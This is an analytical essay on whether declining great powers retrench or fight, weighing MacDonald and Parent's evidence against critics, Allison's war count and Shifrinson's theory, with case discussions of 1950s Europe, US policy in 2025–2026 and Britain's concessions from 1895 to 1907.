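Retrenchment is clearly the more common response under the generous codings. It is probably also more common under the strict ones, although the true rate could be below one half. The evidence on war is much weaker. Even if only one of the eighteen declines led to war, the true risk could be as high as 27 percent, and if four did, it could be nearly one half. Eighteen cases are too few to distinguish a 1 percent risk of great-power war from a 27 percent risk.

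These intervals are also too narrow, because the cases are not independent. Britain is the declining power in six of the sixteen, and Germany is the rising power in eight, as Defense One's reviewer found. Britain was an island with a strong navy, a parliament and a habit of weighing costs each time it declined, so its sixth decline adds less information than another state's first decline would. Germany's gains likewise all came from the same growing economy in central Europe.

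Some declining powers also helped each other retrench. Russia and Britain, which both appear in the data in the 1900s, settled their old rivalry that decade, leaving each with one fewer enemy to prepare for. A single agreement made retrenchment easier in two cases that are counted as separate.

Counting states instead of declines roughly allows for this. The United States and China never fall in rank in the book's data, so at most seven states account for all sixteen cases. One war among seven independent cases would give an interval from 0.4 to 58 percent. This overcorrects, since Britain in 1946 had little in common with Britain in 1872, but the effective number of independent cases must lie between seven and sixteen.

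The finding that most declining powers retrench depends noticeably on Britain, which was the best at it. If all six British cases are retrenchments, the other powers retrenched in only five to seven of their ten. Defense One's reviewer suspects that the book may have captured British and German habits of strategy more than a general rule about declining powers. That may be too harsh, since France and Russia account for four of the six detailed case studies and retrenched to some degree in all four.

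Only three of the sixteen cases come after the Second World War, and none of the six studied in detail does. 马 doubts that the same conditions still apply. Economic power became far more concentrated after 1945, which left fewer allies able to take over a burden. Nuclear weapons made invasion less likely, but they also made any mistake more dangerous and might embolden leaders who feel protected by them.

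Finally, not all sixteen losses of rank were losses of leadership. Defense One's reviewer argues that a state minds losing first place much more than slipping from third to fifth, because the leading power sets the rules. The reviewer counts only one peaceful change at the top, from Britain to the United States. If states fight over leadership, most of the sixteen cases are about something less important, and the relevant sample is close to one.

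### Whether GDP picks out the right declines

The longest-running objection is that a fall in the GDP ranking is not what leaders mean by decline. *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012), published in the same journal as the 2011 article, contains responses to that article from Kyle Haynes and William Thompson and a reply from MacDonald and Parent. Zelikow cites Haynes's letter as an earlier version of his own complaint about the GDP measure.

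MacDonald and Parent gave much the same reply in 2012 and 2018, that GDP is objective and that they know of no other index of decline that works across countries and periods. They add that their critics accept the underlying argument. Zelikow does accept it, but he thinks measuring decline by GDP is wrong in principle. He sees decline as partly a set of beliefs about where a country is heading, which leaders act on whether or not the statistics support them.

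His main example is China. Tens of millions of people starved during the Great Leap Forward of 1958–1962, and the drive to industrialise failed, yet the book records no Chinese decline. China became more aggressive in this period, completing its break with Moscow, attacking India and later sending a large force to support North Vietnam. During the Cultural Revolution a few years later, China, still led by Mao Zedong, lost ground to the Soviet Union and took the opposite course, seeking better relations with the United States.

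Zelikow also notes that the United States and pre-1914 Germany are missing. In the 1970s many Americans believed their country was in decline, and their governments responded with a mixture of policies. President Carter wanted to withdraw from South Korea but resistance stopped him, while American policy in the Middle East became more active. Zelikow is not sure that retrenchment was the main theme.

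Adding two Chinese cases, one American and one German, for a total of 20, gives a rough idea of how much these omissions matter. China's turn towards Washington counts as retrenchment and the American case might, but China after 1958 and Germany in 1914 do not. The share of declining powers that retrenched is then 60 to 75 percent (12 to 15 of 20), down from 69 to 81 percent. That is still a majority, but two of the four added cases were aggressive, so the omitted cases look worse than the included ones.

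Zelikow would prefer an openly subjective list of cases, drawn from periods in each country's history when its leaders seriously debated decline. It would include 1949 to 1954, when some Americans considered a preventive war. Although he is otherwise critical of MacDonald and Parent's data, he expects, though this is a guess, that the new cases would support them even if the list tripled in size.

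Parent has an answer to part of this objection. In a video for the University of Notre Dame, he said that declining states turned out to be very aware of their decline. If so, the GDP measure produces few false alarms. But the objection is mostly about states missing from the list, and his answer does not address those.

A list based on beliefs would have the opposite problem of including many imaginary declines. In The Ideas Letter's *Is the United States in Decline?*, the political scientist Stephen Walt recalls American fears of decline that proved wrong after the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, under President Nixon, and again in the 1980s. Including such cases would hardly matter when studying whether fear of decline causes war, since an imaginary decline can frighten a government as much as a real one. But it would matter a lot when studying whether retrenchment reverses decline,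 because a state that was never declining will appear to recover whatever it does.

GDP is therefore a better measure than leaders' beliefs for studying recovery, but a worse one for studying preventive war. MacDonald and Parent use GDP for both, which is one reason to trust their finding about retrenchment more than their finding about war.

### What counts as retrenchment

The count also depends on how widely one defines retrenchment. MacDonald and Parent write in their 2011 article, as quoted by the Cato Institute, that retrenching states renounce risky ties, rely more on allies or adversaries, reduce military obligations and impose adjustments on their own populations. According to the book, a state can retrench at home by cutting military spending, changing the structure of its forces, reforming institutions or investing in production. Abroad, it can redeploy forces, calm potential flashpoints,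 hand responsibilities to others or strengthen its defences in the places that matter most.

Great powers often take some of these eight kinds of measure, whether or not they are declining. If a great power had a 20 percent chance of taking each one in a given five-year period, independently of the others, it would have an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of taking at least one. MacDonald and Parent surely required more than one measure before they coded a state as retrenching, so this calculation overstates how often a power that was not declining would be counted. But the retrenchment rate for declining powers means little without the rate for powers that were not declining, and their headline figures do not include that rate.

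The five-year averages for personnel, spending and disputes are better evidence because they compare declining powers with others. They show that declining powers behaved somewhat more cautiously on several separate measures. The difference is real but modest, and a phrase like "most declining powers retrenched" makes it sound larger than it is.

MacDonald and Parent count a new alliance as a way of sharing burdens, and it often is one. But an alliance is also a promise to fight for another state, so states that sign an average of 3.6 agreements in five years might be taking on commitments as fast as they shed them.

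One defence of the broad definition is that it makes retrenchment a neutral description instead of a judgement, for which 马 praises the book. Earlier writers tended to ask whether a state had overreacted or underreacted to decline, which is easy to decide in hindsight. MacDonald and Parent use the depth of a state's decline to predict how much it should retrench, then compare the prediction with what the state did. This at least makes their predictions testable, and those for Russia in 1903 and France in 1925 were wrong.

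马 makes a different criticism, which seems stronger. The book claims that declining powers tend to retrench and that the depth of decline determines how they do it, but its case studies mostly test the second claim. They compare states that retrenched in different ways, so they cannot show why a state would retrench instead of starting a preventive war. Showing that would require comparing retrenching states with ones that seriously considered war or chose it.

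Writers who look at great powers in general tend to find much less caution. The political scientist Tudor Onea (2016) found that great powers have rarely practised restraint, counting wars between states, smaller uses of force and commitments abroad. This contradicts MacDonald and Parent less directly than it might seem to, because restraint means doing little abroad, and a state can retrench by reducing what it does while still doing a lot. A power that closes ten of its forty overseas garrisons has retrenched substantially, but with thirty left it would still not be called restrained.

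Onea's finding limits what to expect from retrenchment, because a declining power that cuts back by a quarter can still go to war to defend the other three quarters.

### Whether retrenchment brings recovery

MacDonald and Parent's most attractive finding for a policymaker is that six of the fifteen powers they code as retrenching regained their rank, while none of the other three did. This is weak evidence that retrenchment works, because so few powers did not retrench. If retrenchment made no difference and the six recoveries fell at random among the eighteen powers, none of the three would recover 27 percent of the time (the 220 ways to choose three powers from the twelve that did not recover, divided by the 816 ways to choose three from all eighteen).

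The stricter coding could make the evidence stronger or weaker. If all six powers that recovered were among the eleven clear cases of retrenchment, chance would produce that pattern about 2.5 percent of the time. But if one of the four ambiguous powers recovered, the strict coding would count it as a state that regained its rank without retrenching. The claim that only retrenching powers recover therefore depends on how one classifies a few doubtful cases.

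It is also unclear how retrenchment would raise a state's GDP ranking. If a state spends 4 percent of its GDP on defence, cuts this by a quarter and invests all the savings at a return of 10 percent, it invests an extra 1 percent of GDP each year, which adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. A state 3 percent behind the rival that overtook it would then need about thirty years to catch up, assuming the two would otherwise grow equally fast. Ordinary differences in growth between countries are many times larger than 0.1 percentage points.

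Retrenchment could help more by keeping a state out of an expensive war, which might save it far more than 1 percent of GDP a year. MacDonald and Parent's argument relies partly on this plausible effect. But a state can also regain its position because its rival suffers a war, revolution or depression, and its own policy may then have had nothing to do with the recovery.

The size of the decline also makes it hard to tell whether retrenchment helps states recover. A small decline may reverse itself, and it lets a state retrench without giving up anything vital, so it could produce both retrenchment and recovery even if neither affected the other. Separating the effect of retrenchment from that of a small decline would require comparing states with similar declines but different policies, and few such pairs exist because only three powers failed to retrench.

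Defense One's reviewer reports that, according to the book, even states that retrench have less than a 50 percent chance of recovering, though MacDonald and Parent maintain that retrenchment is the only way to recover.

Recovering from decline can create new dangers. Russia retrenched after Japan defeated it in 1905, and by 1912 the speed of its recovery had astonished the rest of Europe. MacDonald and Parent conclude that retrenchment worked but that reform did not go far enough or last long enough. Zelikow thinks this understates the problem. Russian leaders had backed down in one Balkan crisis after another and now felt strong enough to stand firm, while their country's revival alarmed Germany. He suspects that successful retrenchment can put countries in more danger than the decline that prompted it. One case cannot establish that, but it shows that regaining rank is a poor measure of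 whether a state has become safer.

### Why Graham Allison counts more wars

The best-known count of power transitions, the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, shows a much higher rate of war than MacDonald and Parent found. It presents sixteen cases from the past 500 years in which a major rising power challenged a major ruling one. Allison counts twelve of them as ending in war, or 75 percent. The highest figure from MacDonald and Parent is four in eighteen, or 22 percent.

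Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so the two counts must be measuring different things. The exact 95 percent interval for Allison's count is 48 to 93 percent, which barely touches the interval for four wars in eighteen cases and lies well above the interval for one war.

Allison goes back to around 1500, when European monarchs fought each other routinely, with or without a power transition, while MacDonald and Parent start in 1870. Their period includes both world wars, but also the decades since 1945, when great powers have had nuclear weapons and have avoided fighting each other directly on a large scale.

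The length of each case also affects how likely it is to include a war. MacDonald and Parent count wars that broke out close to the time a state lost its place, while a rivalry between a ruling and a rising power can last for generations. If the risk of war is a constant 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one war is 10 percent in a five-year window, 64 percent in a fifty-year rivalry and 75 percent in a sixty-nine-year rivalry. The same annual risk can therefore produce both Allison's figure and one in the middle of MacDonald and Parent's range.

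Allison also selects cases differently. He looks for major rivalries, and historians are more likely to remember a rivalry as major if it ended in a war. MacDonald and Parent select cases by GDP ranking, so their data include changes of rank that few people noticed at the time. This makes their count less vulnerable to hindsight, but in many of their cases nobody had much reason to fight.

Critics have disputed some of Allison's individual cases. Defense One's reviewer objects to treating Germany's rise relative to Britain and France after the Second World War as a transition like any other, since all three relied on the United States for protection. Allison counts that case as peaceful, so removing it would leave twelve wars in fifteen cases and raise his rate of war to 80 percent. A stricter list would therefore not necessarily show a lower rate of war.

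Both counts cover more than preventive wars. Allison includes a war whether the rising power started it, the ruling power did, or both joined a conflict that began elsewhere. MacDonald and Parent's one to four wars also include any war near a transition, which the declining state did not necessarily choose. Both figures therefore overstate how often declining powers attack to stop a rival from overtaking them, and Allison's could overstate it by a great deal.

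Defense Priorities' *War is a choice, not a trap* (2022) adds that Allison is unclear about what his figure implies. In some places he writes that good leadership can avoid the trap, and in others that even determined leaders failed to escape it. A 75 percent rate is compatible with both claims because it measures how often these rivalries ended in war, not whether different decisions would have prevented those wars.

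### Tests of expected decline

Both counts are based on changes in power that took place, whereas the bargaining models concern changes that leaders expect. Researchers can test the models more directly by using what was known at the time to estimate how far power was likely to shift between many pairs of states, then checking whether wars were more common when the expected shift was large. This also gives them thousands of observations instead of eighteen.

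Studies conflict on whether expected decline leads states to fight. Douglas Lemke's *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003) found little support for the idea, while Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) found that larger expected shifts in power made war more likely. It is difficult to estimate what leaders expected, and different methods could easily lead to different answers.

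Even if Bell and Johnson are right, most declining powers could still avoid war. Suppose a pair of rivals has a 1 percent chance of war in a given year, and an expected shift in power triples that chance. The chance of war within five years would then rise from about 5 percent to about 14 percent. Even with that large increase, roughly six in seven declining powers would remain at peace, which is within the range MacDonald and Parent found.

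## The conditions that favour retrenchment

Between three and five of the sixteen declining powers in MacDonald and Parent's book did not retrench, depending on how one codes the doubtful cases. MacDonald and Parent explain why some powers retrenched and others did not mainly by a state's surroundings. They name four conditions that can each be favourable or unfavourable to retrenchment.

| Condition | Favourable when | Why it should lead to retrenchment |
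| --- | --- | --- |
| Available allies | Local powers are willing and able to contain a rising state | The declining power can hand its tasks over instead of dropping them |
| Independent commitments | Giving up one commitment does not undermine the others | It can leave one place without setting off a chain of losses |
| Conquest calculus | Defence has the advantage over attack | A rival cannot easily seize what it leaves behind |
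| Low rank | The state is near the bottom of the great powers | A further fall could end its great-power status, so it has to act quickly |

The term "conquest calculus" refers to how much states can gain by force, given geography, technology and defences. Like the conditions about allies and commitments, it affects whether retrenchment is safe, while rank affects whether it is urgent. A leading power can lose several points of GDP share and still be first or second, so its leaders can put off unpopular cuts. It also tends to have the most commitments, even though it is under the least pressure to cut them.

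A great power's commitments can depend on each other through geography or reputation. The link is hard to dispute when losing one country would expose the next to invasion. It is weaker when leaders worry only that withdrawing from one country will make their promises elsewhere less credible, since researchers have found little evidence that observers judge states this way.

In 2024 MacDonald and Parent applied the conditions to the American position in the Middle East. They thought that American interests there were largely independent of one another, since a revival of the jihadist group ISIS, for example, would not necessarily help Iran get a nuclear weapon. They also thought that defence had the advantage. No state in the region had been forced to cede territory since 1922, and there had been about one minor land grab per decade over the past fifty years. One reason is that most of the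 region's armies exist to protect their own governments and are bad at invading. This weakness makes conquest less likely, but it also makes the region's states less useful as allies, because their armies are bad at guarding distant sea lanes.

### How well the conditions predict retrenchment

Each condition is a poor predictor of retrenchment by itself, but the number of favourable conditions appears to predict it well. All seven powers with three or four favourable conditions retrenched, compared with four to six of the nine powers with two or fewer.

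If the conditions made no difference, every failure to retrench would fall in the group of nine about 3 percent of the time under the strict coding, which counts five failures, and about 15 percent of the time under the generous coding, which counts three. The result is therefore fairly strong under the strict coding and weak under the generous one. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for seven out of seven runs from 59 to 100 percent, so "always" should not be taken literally.

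The conditions add little predictive power. Predicting that every declining power would retrench is correct in 11 to 13 of the sixteen cases, compared with 10 to 12 when predicting that only powers with at least three favourable conditions would do so.

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, which leaves an average of one case per combination. With so few cases, no analysis can show which conditions matter most, or whether any three favour retrenchment as much as any other three. The line between "few" and "many" favourable conditions can also be drawn in four places, and a researcher who tried all four would be more likely to find one that separates the cases neatly.

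The conditions are hard to code independently of the outcome. An ally that took over a task was evidently available, but if no ally did, a researcher has to judge whether one could have. Hindsight makes that judgement easier than it was at the time. The conditions therefore seem more useful as a list of mechanisms to look for in particular cases than as a formula.

### The speed of decline

MacDonald and Parent's earlier work gave most weight to the speed of decline and found that faster decline brought deeper retrenchment. The alliance figures suggest that retrenchment was partly a choice, because states do not sign treaties automatically when growth slows. But the book's two case studies of deep decline do not fit this pattern, so it may not hold when decline is severe.

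The finding is compatible with bargaining theory if none of these economic declines was fast enough to make peace impossible. Whether any was that fast depends on how strongly economic size affects the odds of winning a war.

Suppose two states each produce 20 percent of the great powers' combined GDP and each have an even chance of winning a war between them. In one year, one state loses 0.8 percentage points of its share to the other, the slowest decline that MacDonald and Parent would call deep. With the discount factor and war costs used earlier, a state with an even chance of winning attacks if that chance is about to fall by more than 6.7 percentage points.

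| Odds of winning depend on the ratio of | Chance of winning a year later | Fall, in points | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | 48.0% | 2.0 | Peace |
| GDP squared | 46.0% | 4.0 | Peace |
| GDP cubed | 44.0% | 6.0 | Peace, narrowly |
| GDP to the fourth power | 42.1% | 7.9 | War |

The reconciliation therefore holds unless small differences in economic size have very large effects on the battlefield. Even in the last row, war occurs only because the rising state dictates all later terms. Powell's condition, which does not depend on who has the bargaining power, would require a fall of about 27 points in a year, far more than any ordinary economic decline would cause.

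This makes the peaceful record easier to explain but less reassuring. If the sample contains only slow shifts, we cannot learn from it how states respond to fast ones. A government can double its army in a few years or acquire nuclear weapons while its economy grows at 3 percent. Military power can therefore change much faster than GDP, and a list of declines chosen by GDP will include such cases only by chance.

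### Regime type and domestic interests

*Graceful Decline?* concludes that researchers have overstated how much democracies, bureaucracies and interest groups inhibit retrenchment. It finds that democracies and autocracies retrenched about equally often, but eighteen cases are too few to rule out that democracy makes retrenchment considerably harder or easier. If nine of the cases were democracies and nine were not, and seven in each group retrenched, the 95 percent interval for the difference in retrenchment rates would extend almost 40 percentage points in either direction.

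Domestic interests could also undermine retrenchment after it has begun. A government might announce cuts, then find that a powerful ministry or a shipbuilding region has saved the most expensive items. A study that records only whether a state retrenched would miss this if it counted the attempt as retrenchment. *Security With Solvency* (2019), a dissertation on why some attempts at retrenchment fail, argues that a great power fails when it cannot extricate itself from existing commitments and so never frees the resources it needs for more serious threats.

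### Handing a region to a successor

A great power can withdraw more easily when it has a successor state, a local power able and willing to take over its tasks. Haynes (2014) makes this central to his theory in *Decline and Devolution*. A declining state still has interests in a region but lacks the resources to protect them, so it withdraws when it expects another state to do so.

A suitable successor must have enough military capacity to keep order and hold compatible views about whom to fear. A strong neighbour with different enemies may use its new freedom for its own purposes. Haynes combines the successor's suitability with the region's importance to predict when a state will withdraw and how fast. In their response, *Retrenchment and Regional Tradeoffs*, Parent and MacDonald summarise the prediction as earlier withdrawal where there is a compatible successor and faster withdrawal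 where the region matters less. They have "qualms about the nitty-gritty" but think the theory improves on earlier work.

The main advantage of analysing retrenchment region by region is that it can explain why the same state leaves one region and stays in another. The state's government, budget and rate of decline are the same in both cases, so comparing them rules out several alternative explanations that complicate comparisons between countries. This approach also produces several observations from one decline, although they are not independent because troops withdrawn from one region may go to another.

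Haynes's earlier dissertation, *Decline and Devotion* (2012), tests the theory on British naval policy before the First World War, the Nixon doctrine, Britain's withdrawal from its bases east of Suez, and the Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe under Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet case looks like the hardest for the theory because it is difficult to name a friendly power that took over Moscow's role in Eastern Europe.

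A great power can also withdraw all its troops but keep its influence through local authorities, which Graefrath calls "delegating". The Soviet Union did this in Romania, completing its withdrawal in the summer of 1958. Graefrath argues that rivals get an opening when a great power loses authority over a place, which need not happen when its troops leave. Authority can still erode later. Romania pursued an increasingly independent foreign policy in the 1960s, though it stayed in the Soviet alliance.

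### When the successor cannot safely arm: Europe in the 1950s

The United States tried to hand the defence of Western Europe to the Europeans in the early Cold War, and failed. The case shows that a great power can badly want to leave, have allies rich enough to replace it, and still stay. It cannot show how decline affects policy, because the United States was not in decline.

American leaders did not want to keep large numbers of troops in Europe permanently. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether the new NATO alliance meant stationing large numbers of troops there more or less permanently, and Acheson answered with "a clear and absolute 'No.'" While serving as NATO's first supreme commander, Dwight Eisenhower wrote that the whole project would have failed if the American troops stationed in Europe for national defence were not home within ten years. As president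 from 1953, he pushed hard for a European force that could replace them.

*Stuck Onshore*, a study of why this plan failed, notes that it required German soldiers. NATO's planners thought they could stop a Soviet invasion only by fighting as far east as possible, which meant in West Germany. France planned to expand from five divisions to twenty by the end of 1953, but American analysts still expected the continental allies to have only about 78 percent as many trained personnel as the Soviet bloc, 30 percent as many armoured vehicles and 10 percent as much artillery. They estimated that West Germany could support a peacetime force of about a million men.

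West Germany would be almost defenceless while it built that force. The Central Intelligence Agency thought that Moscow would seriously consider war if convinced that nothing else could stop full rearmament, and British intelligence reached a similar conclusion. An invasion would also threaten France. American planners expected Soviet forces to be consolidating west of the Rhine within ten days and to reach the Pyrenees in 50 to 60. The French prime minister, René Pleven, asked American leaders why the Russians would not attack before the Western build-up was complete.

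France played for time. In October 1950, Pleven's government proposed a European army in which German units could be no larger than a battalion of about a thousand men. His defence minister, Jules Moch, later acknowledged that the plan was a subterfuge to prevent German rearmament. After the allies had negotiated a more workable version, the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, demanded an end to the occupation regime in return for troops, and this demand took years more to settle. The French National Assembly rejected the resulting treaty in August 1954 by 319 votes to 264.

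West Germany joined NATO the following year, with limits on its weapons and the size of its forces. Soviet leaders found this easier to tolerate because the American troops there also kept Germany under control. Eisenhower's administration tried again from 1956 by helping its allies get nuclear weapons, but during a long crisis over Berlin the West Germans came to believe that this too might start a war. Under President Kennedy, the United States gave up its plans to leave.

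German rearmament was the kind of fast shift in power that bargaining theory describes, except that the retrenching power was creating it and the rival was losing ground. Suppose the Soviet Union had an 80 percent chance of winning a war in Europe and German rearmament would cut this to 50 percent. With the war costs used earlier, rearmament would have to take about nine years to avoid giving Moscow a reason to attack. If American atomic bombing raised the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.4 a year, five years would be enough. Acheson and the French can be seen as disagreeing about that cost. Acheson thought fear of atomic bombing would deter the Soviets, while the French doubted it and wanted to slow everything down.

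The usual explanation for Europe's reluctance is that its governments preferred to let Americans pay for their defence. *Stuck Onshore* objects that this does not explain why France rearmed energetically while West Germany held back. That seems right, but France had another obvious motive to rearm, fear of Germany, whose troops had occupied the country only a few years before. American and British intelligence reports show that the French did not invent the Soviet danger, but they cannot show how much it mattered to French ministers compared with the German one.

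None of MacDonald and Parent's four conditions appears to have favoured retrenchment either. The allies could not yet contain the Soviet Union, the loss of West Germany would have exposed France, a Soviet attack looked likely to succeed, and the United States ranked first. The conditions also leave out timing, which mattered in this case because an ally may have the wealth to become a successor but be unable to survive the years it would take.

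### What the rising state wants from the declining one

A rising state may have reasons to keep a declining power strong. In *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations*, Shifrinson (2018) argues that a rising state supports a declining one that can help it against other great powers, and preys on one that cannot. The theory comes from his book *Rising Titans, Falling Giants*, published the same year.

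A declining state's usefulness to a rising state depends on whether other great powers threaten the rising state, whether the declining state is in the right place to help, whether it could recover, and whether it has a domestic constituency for cooperation. The declining state's military strength then determines how assertively the rising state acts toward it.

| | Declining state is militarily strong | Declining state is militarily weak |
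| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful against other great powers | Bolstering: limited help | Strengthening: extensive help to keep it a great power |
| Not useful | Weakening: gradual, cautious pressure | Relegation: an all-out effort to end its great-power status |

Britain after 1945 is Shifrinson's main example of support. While Britain still had considerable forces, the United States bargained hard over loans and refused a formal alliance. After British military strength collapsed in early 1947, Washington provided large-scale economic aid through the Marshall Plan and then a military commitment through NATO. Britain needed rescuing only once it was weak, and while it was strong it might have dragged the United States into a conflict.

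The Soviet Union had no such value to the United States in the 1980s, because no third great power threatened both of them. While Soviet forces in Europe remained strong, Washington pressed for arms agreements that would shift the balance gradually. After the revolutions of 1989 undermined the Soviet position in Eastern Europe, Washington pushed for German unification inside NATO. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks essay on the book, reports that American strategists were exploring further NATO expansion by March 1990. A theory in which great powers want to economise would predict that they pull back when their main rival fades, but Shifrinson's theory predicts that they advance.

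Cutting the army can therefore be either harmless or very dangerous for a declining state, depending on whether the rising state needs a partner. If it does, military weakness may bring the declining state more help. If it does not, the declining state's army is what keeps the rising state's demands modest. The four conditions do not capture this, since a declining state could have good allies and independent commitments and still misjudge what its rival will do after the army is cut.

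The evidence comes mostly from two declines, both of which historians interpret differently. In *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, her introduction to a set of reviews of Shifrinson's book, the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson doubts his claim that the Soviet Union was trying to bolster Britain in 1945 and 1946. Moscow was then demanding control of a former Italian colony and a base on the Turkish Straits, both in areas Britain had long dominated. The Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov had written to Stalin that they needed American support "to knock Britain down from her positions".

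Larson also questions the American case. She cites Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who worked on the National Security Council at the time. In their account, President Bush wanted Gorbachev to succeed, and the Soviet Union still had leverage through more than 400,000 troops in East Germany. Zelikow and Rice have a stake in how people remember the policy, but the troop figure makes it hard to claim that Soviet weakness in Europe was already obvious in early 1990. Shifrinson could answer that those troops were little use once the governments around them had changed sides. The dispute shows how much the theory depends on judging military strength as leaders saw it.

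Another reviewer, Stacie Goddard, points out that a state's usefulness also depends on policy. Japan's location does not change, but Japan matters more to the United States when Washington sees China as a threat than when it sees China as a responsible partner. If leaders' views determine which states are useful, Shifrinson's material conditions explain less than they appear to.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

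MacDonald and Parent published their analysis of the Middle East in May 2024, so later American policy offers a small test of it, using events they could not have known about when they coded the case. They found that allies, independent commitments and the conquest calculus favoured retrenchment there, while rank did not. They expected retrenchment to be gradual, because the United States was declining slowly from first place and still dominated the region. It had already cut its troops there from more than 250,000 at the height of the war on terrorism to about a tenth of that.

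As written, the National Security Strategy that the Trump administration issued in December 2025 largely fits the prediction. It prioritises the Western Hemisphere, treats the Middle East as less central than before and calls for wealthy allies to take primary responsibility for their own regions. NATO members had already agreed in June 2025 to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and related needs by 2035. Both the ally condition and Haynes's theory predict this shifting of burdens to available allies.

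Allies' exposure to attack matters as much as their wealth. *Stuck Onshore* argues that Europe is now a good candidate for an American withdrawal and East Asia a less certain one. Germany no longer has a hostile army on its border, so it can rearm with much less risk than in 1950. South Korea is close to the Chinese mainland, and China's growing ability to keep American forces at a distance makes it harder for the United States to protect an ally while it rearms. Pressing allies to arm quickly could therefore work in Europe but be dangerous in East Asia.

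American military spending fits the pattern of retrenchment less well. The administration requested about $1 trillion for national defence in the 2026 fiscal year, roughly 13 percent more than the year before. If retrenchment means reducing the overall cost of foreign policy, shifting burdens to allies while raising one's own budget does not qualify, and is closer to moving resources from one theatre to another. Slow cuts by a top-ranked power would be consistent with the rank condition, but a requested increase of 13 percent is hard to count as a slow cut.

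Shifrinson's theory gives a better reason for keeping American forces strong. China has Japan, India and Russia as neighbours, so it could in principle find the United States useful. But Shifrinson notes that this would require Washington to cooperate with Beijing against other states, a remote prospect while Washington is organising a coalition against China. Without such cooperation, a strong American military would keep China cautious in pressing the United States.

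The war on Iran is the clearest failure of the prediction. The United States and Israel began it on 28 February 2026, in the region where three of the four conditions favoured leaving. MacDonald and Parent had allowed for a reversal if local efforts to contain an Iranian bid for dominance collapsed, or if the war in Gaza escalated and drew Iran in. Iran was not close to dominating the region by 2026. Israel had badly damaged Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah in 2024, and Syria's Iran-friendly government had fallen that December. The Gaza war did spread, so the second exception is closer to applying, but exceptions this broad make the forecast difficult to prove wrong.

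The conquest calculus may partly explain the miss, because it concerns whether a state can take and hold territory, and bombing a weapons programme requires neither. Even if the Middle East is a terrible place to conquer, a state could still be tempted to bomb it. The war was preventive to the extent that it aimed to stop a future Iranian nuclear weapon. But Iran is a much weaker regional state, so the war is little evidence of whether the United States would attack China to halt its rise.

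Israel's part in the war is harder for the theory to explain. MacDonald and Parent list Israel first among the capable local allies that make American retrenchment easier, though they warn that such partners might drag the United States into an unwanted conflict. Israel had the capacity that Haynes looks for in a successor, and it saw Iran as a threat. Yet the United States fought alongside Israel instead of leaving it to deal with Iran alone.

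## Britain gives way to the United States and finds allies, 1895–1907

Writers on retrenchment cite Britain before the First World War more than any other case. Between 1895 and 1907 Britain gave way to the United States in three disputes, withdrew most of its forces from the Americas, allied with Japan and settled its colonial quarrels with France and Russia. In the same years it fought its most expensive war since Napoleon's time and moved towards a naval race with Germany, so the case is a less clear example of retrenchment than its reputation suggests.

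### Output and ships

In 1895 the American economy was already more than 50 percent larger than Britain's. Angus Maddison estimates that Britain produced about $162 billion that year, in 1990 dollars, and the United States about $255 billion. By 1907 the figures were about $205 billion and $442 billion. Germany was also gaining on Britain. In *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, Maddison puts German output at $71 billion in 1870 and $237 billion in 1913, when Britain's was about $225 billion.

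MacDonald and Parent study two pre-war British declines in detail and date them to 1872 and 1908, roughly when American and then German output passed Britain's. Britain's famous concessions fall between those dates. If each case is coded by the state's behaviour in the five years after it loses rank, the best-known retrenchment in the literature hardly enters the statistics.

At sea, Britain was still far ahead. Hansard's *Effective Fighting Ships Tonnage*, a minister's answer to a question in Parliament, gives the following figures.

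| Year | Britain (tons) | United States (tons) | Germany (tons) | British tons per American ton | British tons per German ton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1890 | 1,119,095 | 120,125 | 165,064 | 9.3 | 6.8 |
| 1900 | 1,889,614 | 209,300 | 293,461 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| 1907 | 1,885,966 | 547,222 | 447,820 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The 1907 figures leave out gunboats, sloops and older battleships. Britain had many of these, so the table probably exaggerates its relative decline after 1900. Even so, by 1907 the American navy was larger than the German one and had grown faster. Britain gave way to the United States and competed with Germany, so the size of their navies cannot explain the choice.

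### Venezuela, the canal and Alaska

*Our Brothers Across the Ocean?* (Adams 2002) gives the fullest account of these disputes. It studies British policy under Lord Lansdowne, foreign secretary from 1900 to 1905. The first dispute, over British Guiana's border with Venezuela, came before his tenure. In July 1895 the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain accept arbitration and declared the United States "practically sovereign on this continent". The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, did not reply until December, when he refused. On 17 December President Grover Cleveland sent Congress a message that hinted at war, after which Salisbury accepted arbitration.

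In October 1899 the arbitration tribunal awarded most of the disputed land to British Guiana, but Britain had conceded the principle that Washington could intervene in a quarrel between a European power and a Latin American state. Britain was not outgunned at the time. Scientific American's *The Naval Resources of the United States and the British Empire* counted 143 British cruisers to 31 American ones, and the British cruisers had more than five times the tonnage.

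The canal was a more substantial concession. An 1850 treaty barred either country from building a canal across Central America alone or fortifying one. In the war with Spain in 1898, the battleship *Oregon* took two months to sail from San Francisco to the Caribbean, and Americans decided they needed their own canal. The British ambassador, Julian Pauncefote, and the new secretary of state, John Hay, signed a treaty in February 1900 that let the United States build and run one, provided the canal stayed neutral. The Senate then amended the treaty to let American forces defend it.

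Lansdowne rejected the amended treaty in February 1901, mainly because the Senate had rewritten an agreement without consulting Britain. The Admiralty had a more serious objection, that the canal was not in Britain's interest at all because it would strengthen the American navy. Hay sent a more courteous draft within weeks, and by July Lansdowne was telling the cabinet that the ban on fortifications had never been of practical value. The two governments signed the final treaty in November 1901, and Hay wrote to a friend that he had got everything he asked for.

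In bargaining terms, accepting a canal was a dangerous concession because it would strengthen a rival, letting the American fleet move between oceans in days instead of months. Britain accepted it because its leaders had largely stopped treating the United States as a country they might fight.

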